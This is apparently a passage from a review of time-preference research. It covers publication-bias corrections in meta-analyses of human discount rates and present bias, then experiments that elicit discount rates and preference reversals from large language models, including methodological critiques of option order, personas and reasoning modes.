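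Correcting for missing results does not remove a confound that most of the studies share. About a third of the 67 convex-budget articles had no recorded steps to deal with participants' doubt about future payments. If Reddinger is right that people show less present bias when a random draw decides which choice counts, then this usual payment method raises β in nearly every study. The funnel plot would still look symmetrical, because the bias would affect large studies as much as small ones.

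### Discount rates

Selective reporting seems to have a larger effect on estimates of overall impatience. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, collected 927 estimates from 56 published studies. The mean annual discount rate is 80% and the median 37%. A researcher who gets a negative rate will probably suspect a mistake and leave it out, but there is no clear point at which a positive rate becomes too large to believe. If the true rate were 10% and the standard error 20 percentage points, about three estimates in ten would be negative. Leaving out such an estimate may be sensible in a single study, but leaving them all out would double the average across studies to 20%.

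Matousek and colleagues prefer a corrected average of 33%. Their four main correction methods give 15%, 25%, 28% and 33%, and a fifth, which uses sample size as a stand-in for the standard error, gives 63%. The correction is even less certain than these figures suggest, because only 539 of the 927 estimates came with a standard error and the researchers had to approximate the rest.

Matousek and colleagues also give two reasons why the funnel could be lopsided even if no estimates went unreported. Experimenters tend to design their questions to detect low rates, so they measure low rates more precisely. And many price lists never offer a smaller sum later, which makes a negative rate impossible. The second reason does not apply to β, since any list with a front-end delay can produce a β above 1. As a partial test, they looked only at rates between 25% and 75%, well away from zero, and still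 found that less precise estimates were higher. But experimenters could also measure the lower rates within that range more precisely, so the test does not rule out the first reason.

The 22 variables that might explain the remaining differences can be combined into over four million possible regressions. The analysis sampled the regressions that fitted best and averaged their results, giving more weight to better-fitting and simpler models. Less precise estimates were still higher after accounting for these variables. Laboratory experiments and student samples gave higher discount rates, while real and hypothetical payments gave similar ones.

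The average discount rate of 33% reported by Matousek and colleagues can't be converted into a β or a δ, because a discount rate measured from today depends on both. Suppose β is 0.938, the latest corrected average for money, and people otherwise discount at 10% a year. The measured annual rate would be 137% with a one-month delay, 17% with a one-year delay and 10.7% with a ten-year delay. The pooled studies used delays from one week to 50 years, so their average would change with the mix of delays even if everyone had the same preferences.

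## Discounting experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to ask large language models the same questions about money and dates that they ask people. One reason is that companies are handing financial decisions to these models. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) mentions Visa's plan for AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf and JPMorgan Chase's plan to use AI for shareholder votes. People who delegate such choices seldom state a discount rate, so the model's choices depend on its own tendency to discount. Another reason is that social scientists use models as stand-ins for survey subjects, which works only if the models answer as people do.

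A language model receives no payment, does not live through the delay and has nothing to buy, so a δ fitted to its answers is hard to interpret as the weight it puts on its own future well-being. The δ summarises the model's choices under a particular kind of prompt, and there is no reason to expect the same value from other kinds. Fish and colleagues tell the model to choose "for a user", so a low discount rate might reflect what it has learned about bank interest or sound financial advice. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asks which of two states of the world the model would prefer. A survey researcher might instead tell it to answer as a 40-year-old nurse.

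Language models do not deposit cheques or wait for payday, but they learn from text by people who do. In one trial, Fish and colleagues offered Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, $100 now or $105 in a month, and it chose the $100. The reasons in its written explanation were the value of having cash at hand, the chance that the payer might default or the user might forget to collect, and the mental load of waiting for only $5. These correspond to a cash shortage, a payment risk and a fixed cost, all of which can be mistaken for present bias in people. The explanation may not describe what produced the choice, but it shows that these considerations can appear in a model's answers even when payment is hypothetical.

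### Money now against money later

Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and another amount, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount equivalent to $1,000 now. Dividing $1,000 by each of these amounts gives a discount curve. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's curve closely, while an exponential fitted it poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size.

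Every choice included money now, so the results are evidence about the shape of the discount curve but not about β. People's curves can look hyperbolic because their answers respond too little to the length of the delay, and the same could be true of models. The trend with model size is evidence against one version of this explanation, in which the hyperbola comes from mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences, so if mistakes were the cause, larger models should have looked more exponential. But Mazeika and colleagues left models with inconsistent curves out of the main analysis, so the trend describes only the models that remained. They also infer that larger models put considerable weight on the future. A hyperbola falls more slowly at long delays than an exponential that matches it at short ones, but the weight on a distant reward also depends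 on how steep the curve is.

The patience test by Fish and colleagues covers 16 models released between 2024 and November 2025. Each question offers $100 now or a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. The one-month offers rise from $100.10 to $105.00 in steps of ten cents. The model answers each question 20 times, with the options reversed half the time, and explains its reasoning. Fish and colleagues find the annual interest rate that best matches each model's choices. Over all delays, the rates run from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the rates for six of the models by length of delay. The last column gives the β of the quasi-hyperbolic curve that passes through the one-month and one-year rates. With continuous compounding, ln β is the one-year rate minus the one-month rate, divided by 11.

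| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | β from the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.988 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.994 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.998 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.999 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.999 |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 1.001 |

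The other ten models also fall between 0.988 and 1.001. Gemini's near-term rate of 24.8% reflects a small difference in dollars. The model requires about $102.10 in a month, while its rate over longer delays implies $100.90. The extra $1.20 could be a β of 0.988, a 1.2% doubt about payment or a fixed cost of waiting. Fish and colleagues suggest a cost of switching and mention Mazeika and colleagues' hyperbolic discounting as an alternative. As with people, raising the stakes would expose a fixed cost but would not separate β from a constant doubt about payment.

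GPT-4o's rates in this test don't follow a hyperbola either. A hyperbola that matches its 12.7% at one month would imply 12.0% at one year, about twice the measured rate, and 9.9% at five years. The quasi-hyperbolic curve with a β of 0.994 is much closer, predicting 6.3% at six months and 5.2% at five years. The two studies used different amounts and delays, and Mazeika and colleagues usually ask for only "A" or "B", while Fish and colleagues ask for reasons. Finding out which difference matters would require running both prompts on the same model, which would cost very little.

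Fish and colleagues test whether the models can do the arithmetic. They tell each model that the user wants choices consistent with a particular annual rate, from 1% to 20%, and offer amounts just above and just below the point of indifference. The 15 models tested chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. This test resembles the "mirror" tasks with shrunken money, because the correct answer is known and the true β is 1. Fitting β to these answers would show how much false present bias results from calculation errors. Fish and colleagues report only the accuracy, but it is high enough to make a large false bias of this kind unlikely, at least when the prompt states the rate.

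### Are models more patient than people?

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) found language models less patient than people, while *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found them more patient. The second study gave models a standard 27-item questionnaire, which psychologists score by fitting the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt), with t in days. The models' k was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for human controls. At those values, a payment 30 days away keeps 72% of its value for people and at least 87% for the models.

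The results from 2024 to 2026 do not establish that models became more patient, because the models, the questions and the human comparison groups all changed. The rates in *EconEvals* also show no common trend. The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, while the rate for Google's rose from 7.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

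The size of the gap is also uncertain. Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimate that the models' k is between an eighth and a third of the human k. Even an eighth of the human k, extrapolated to a year, gives a payment a weight of only 0.63, whereas GPT-5's answers in *EconEvals* imply 0.95. These results are compatible because the models differ, but they show that "more patient than people" can describe annual discount rates from about 5% to nearly 60%.

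Every item on the questionnaire offers the smaller sum today, so the answers can be used to estimate overall impatience (k, in studies of people) but not present bias (β). Rios-Sialer and colleagues write that step-by-step reasoning "amplifies present bias" in a model with 4 billion parameters and makes one with 8 billion more patient, but the questionnaire can only support claims about k for either model.

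### A textbook reversal

Only one of these studies uses a pair of questions that can reveal present bias directly. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. They put both questions in one prompt, told the model to treat them as completely separate, and ran the prompt 100 times on each model. For the four largest recent models at the time, the results were these:

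| Model | Runs with the reversal typical of people | Runs with answers Bini and colleagues class as rational |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93 | 7 |

Taken at face value, the reversals imply a β below 1 for three of the models, whatever the utility function. The size of β can't be estimated from them, because with linear utility and a daily δ close to 1, any β below 0.909 produces the same answers. GPT-4's answers don't show that its β is 1, since under the same assumptions a model with a β of 0.95 would also wait for the $110 both times.

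A preference reversal measured on a single day does not establish that a person will later change their mind, because their preferences may drift in the meantime. A language model's answers to a question about "today" follow the same distribution whenever someone asks, as long as the developer does not update the model and the prompt contains no date or memory of earlier conversations. Its preferences are therefore time invariant. By Halevy's result, a failure of stationarity is then also a failure of time consistency, so the researcher does not need to repeat the questions at a later date. An agent that keeps notes on its earlier plans loses this invariance, because its later prompts contain those plans.

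Bini and colleagues treat each of their 100 runs as an individual participant, but running one prompt 100 times on one model is more like asking one person the same question 100 times. The runs give a very precise estimate of how Claude 3 Opus responds to that wording, but little evidence about other wordings or models, even with p-values below 0.001. Running 100 different wordings once each would be more informative.

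A bigger problem is that a model might be repeating the answer people are known to give. The question comes from Frederick and colleagues' 2002 review, where it illustrates preference reversals, and many textbooks and lecture notes discuss similar questions. A β of about 0.9 predicts the reversal for any amounts in the same ratio, so changing the amounts to $73 and $80.30 would detect a memorised answer to the exact question. Asking the two questions in separate conversations would also detect one. Neither test would detect a model that has learned in general that people prefer immediate money, since that model would reverse on the new amounts too. A researcher who wants a substitute for human subjects may accept imitation, but a bank choosing an automated adviser should want to know whether the reversal persists when the model handles a client's money and nothing in the prompt resembles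 a psychology test.

Varying the premium would give more information than using a single pair. A researcher could raise the later payment from $101 to $150 in small steps, in both the immediate and the postponed pair, and estimate β from the two switching points in the usual way. *EconEvals* already has everything needed for this except the postponed pair.

Bini and colleagues also report that newer and larger models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences. That result pools six questions, five of which concern risk, ambiguity or the framing of prices, so it doesn't show that present bias increases with a model's capabilities. Their study covers models from 2022 to 2024. *EconEvals* tested 2025 models, but only on choices between money now and money later, so the evidence on newer models doesn't include a direct test of β.

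### Option order and repeated answers

Some models tend to choose whichever option is listed first, and others the one listed second. Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined this in an investment test with 960 prompts and 30 models. The choice was between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. When a prompt set a deadline one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, still chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. Its answers depended largely on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward, though the near-even split could be mistaken for indifference or guessing. A discount rate fitted to such choices would be meaningless. Among the other models, only some of the leading commercial ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the option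 that met the deadline in at least 95% of cases.

If the experimenter always lists the sooner payment first, a model that always picks the first option looks extremely impatient. Reversing the order in half of the trials makes it choose each payment half of the time at every amount. In *EconEvals*, such a model would get a reliability score of about 0.5, because the score is 1 minus the average distance between the model's choices and those of a perfectly consistent decision-maker. Fifteen of the 16 models scored at least 0.80 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.75, so position cannot be the main influence on their answers. But researchers have to repeat the check for every new prompt. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues swapped the options, Qwen3-4B's choices were stable in the version without a deadline, and a researcher who had checked only that version would have mistakenly trusted the model in the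 version with one.

In Bini and colleagues' question, the sooner payment is always option A. The reversal requires choosing A in the first scenario and B in the second. A model with a fixed preference for one position would choose the same letter twice, so it would appear consistent and could not produce the reversal. A model that tends to alternate between letters could produce a false reversal. Swapping the options in only one of the scenarios would reveal this tendency.

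Repeating questions is easy with models, but as with people, it measures noise and doesn't reveal errors that recur. Fish and colleagues' method has the advantage of showing the model one offer at a time, so there is no list whose middle could attract its answer. If the model occasionally answers at random, its reliability score falls, but the amount at which it switches stays about the same.

### Names, personas and instructions

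Researchers can assign a model any persona, including an age or a sex, which they can't randomly assign to people. Fish and colleagues added one of 36 first names to the prompt and re-estimated the discount rates of six models. The names were split equally among those typical of white and Black American men and women. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the rates, and the choice of name explained 0.3%. The article gives the delay in this test as one month in one place and one year in another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model with a significant difference by sex, which was in the same direction as in the Global Preference Survey.

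Because the researcher assigns the names, any difference between them is an effect of the name, whereas a difference between actual men and women may have other causes. The difference shows what the model associates with a group, not how the group behaves. The stable rates suggest that irrelevant details in the prompt have little effect, but they are not evidence about β. Every question in this test offered money now, and a model that always assumed a 1% payment risk would have given equally stable answers.

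Prompts that bear on patience have larger effects, at least on some models. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a price list with eight rows and asked only for the number of the row where they would first switch to the later payment. They put an instruction before the list, such as to be future-oriented, to be present-oriented, to be a finance minister or to imagine living through a national disaster. The list allowed discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so the difference between the future-oriented and present-oriented instructions could be at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini came close to this maximum. Both also became more patient when told to be a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine the disaster. None of the models responded to being told that they lived in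 Iran, the United States or Europe.

A model that becomes patient when told to be patient is following an instruction, as an assistant should, but this doesn't show how it chooses without one. Failures to follow the instruction are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, but its answers to identical questions varied so much that Mazyaki and colleagues compare it to a random number generator. It also had to name a switching row without writing down any working, which tests more than patience. The list is also too coarse for a patient model. If 0.95 stands for 19 cents against 20 cents three or four weeks later, a model that discounts at 5% a year would be at the top of the scale unless an instruction made it much less patient.

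The list may also be unable to capture present bias. Mazyaki and colleagues describe the sooner payment as coming "now", but in the prompt they print, it comes in one week. If both payments are in the future, β discounts them equally and doesn't affect the choice.

Bini and colleagues tried milder instructions. Telling models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the six preference questions by about 4 percentage points, and telling them to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered it by about the same amount. These averages don't show whether answers to the question about dates changed.

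### Reasoning on and off

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this off. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models in both modes on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity (someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). Models satisfied the axioms more often when reasoning was on. With reasoning on, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 chose gambles almost exactly by expected value, with nearly linear utility and little distortion of probabilities.

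This matters for time preference in two ways. If utility is close to linear, the estimates need little correction for curvature. If the model does not distort probabilities, it has no certainty effect, so an imagined 5% risk of nonpayment would lower its estimated β only to 0.95. Both inferences assume that the model treats dated payments as it treats gambles, which is doubtful even for people. Compliance with the axioms also does not imply a β of 1, because a quasi-hyperbolic person still ranks dated payments transitively on any one day.

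Tak and colleagues conclude that economists should not use models without reasoning, because these often fail basic tests of coherence. Coherence is a reasonable requirement for fitting δ or β, but reasoning may not affect a model's answers the way reflection affects a person's. Researchers assume that a person has one underlying preference and that reflection removes errors. A language model's reasoned answer may come from a different procedure, such as calculating an interest rate, and step-by-step reasoning moved Rios-Sialer and colleagues' two models in opposite directions. Researchers should report results from the setting that people will use. In *EconEvals*, the newer Claude models answered with extended reasoning off and GPT-5 with it on at a medium level, so part of the difference between the companies' models might come from the settings.

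Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed patience by altering a model's internal activity. In Qwen3-4B, they found a direction in this activity that separates short-term from long-term answers. Adding it to the middle layers while the model was running multiplied the likelihood of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. The direction concerns the near and distant future in general. If it acted on β alone, adding it would change choices between today and next month but not choices between next month and the month after. Nobody has reported this comparison.

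### Waiting for the reply

Li and colleagues (2026) found that waiting for an AI agent's reply made human participants choose less patiently. Administering a choice experiment through a slow chatbot may therefore lower participants' estimated δ. A model would then look more patient compared with people who answered through the chatbot than compared with people who filled in a paper form.

A slow reply could also distort β. If people wait between the pair that includes today and the postponed pair, they become less patient only for whichever pair comes second, so the estimate depends on the order of the pairs, as it does with practice effects. Randomly assigning fast and slow replies would measure the effect, because a person's time preference should not depend on server speed.
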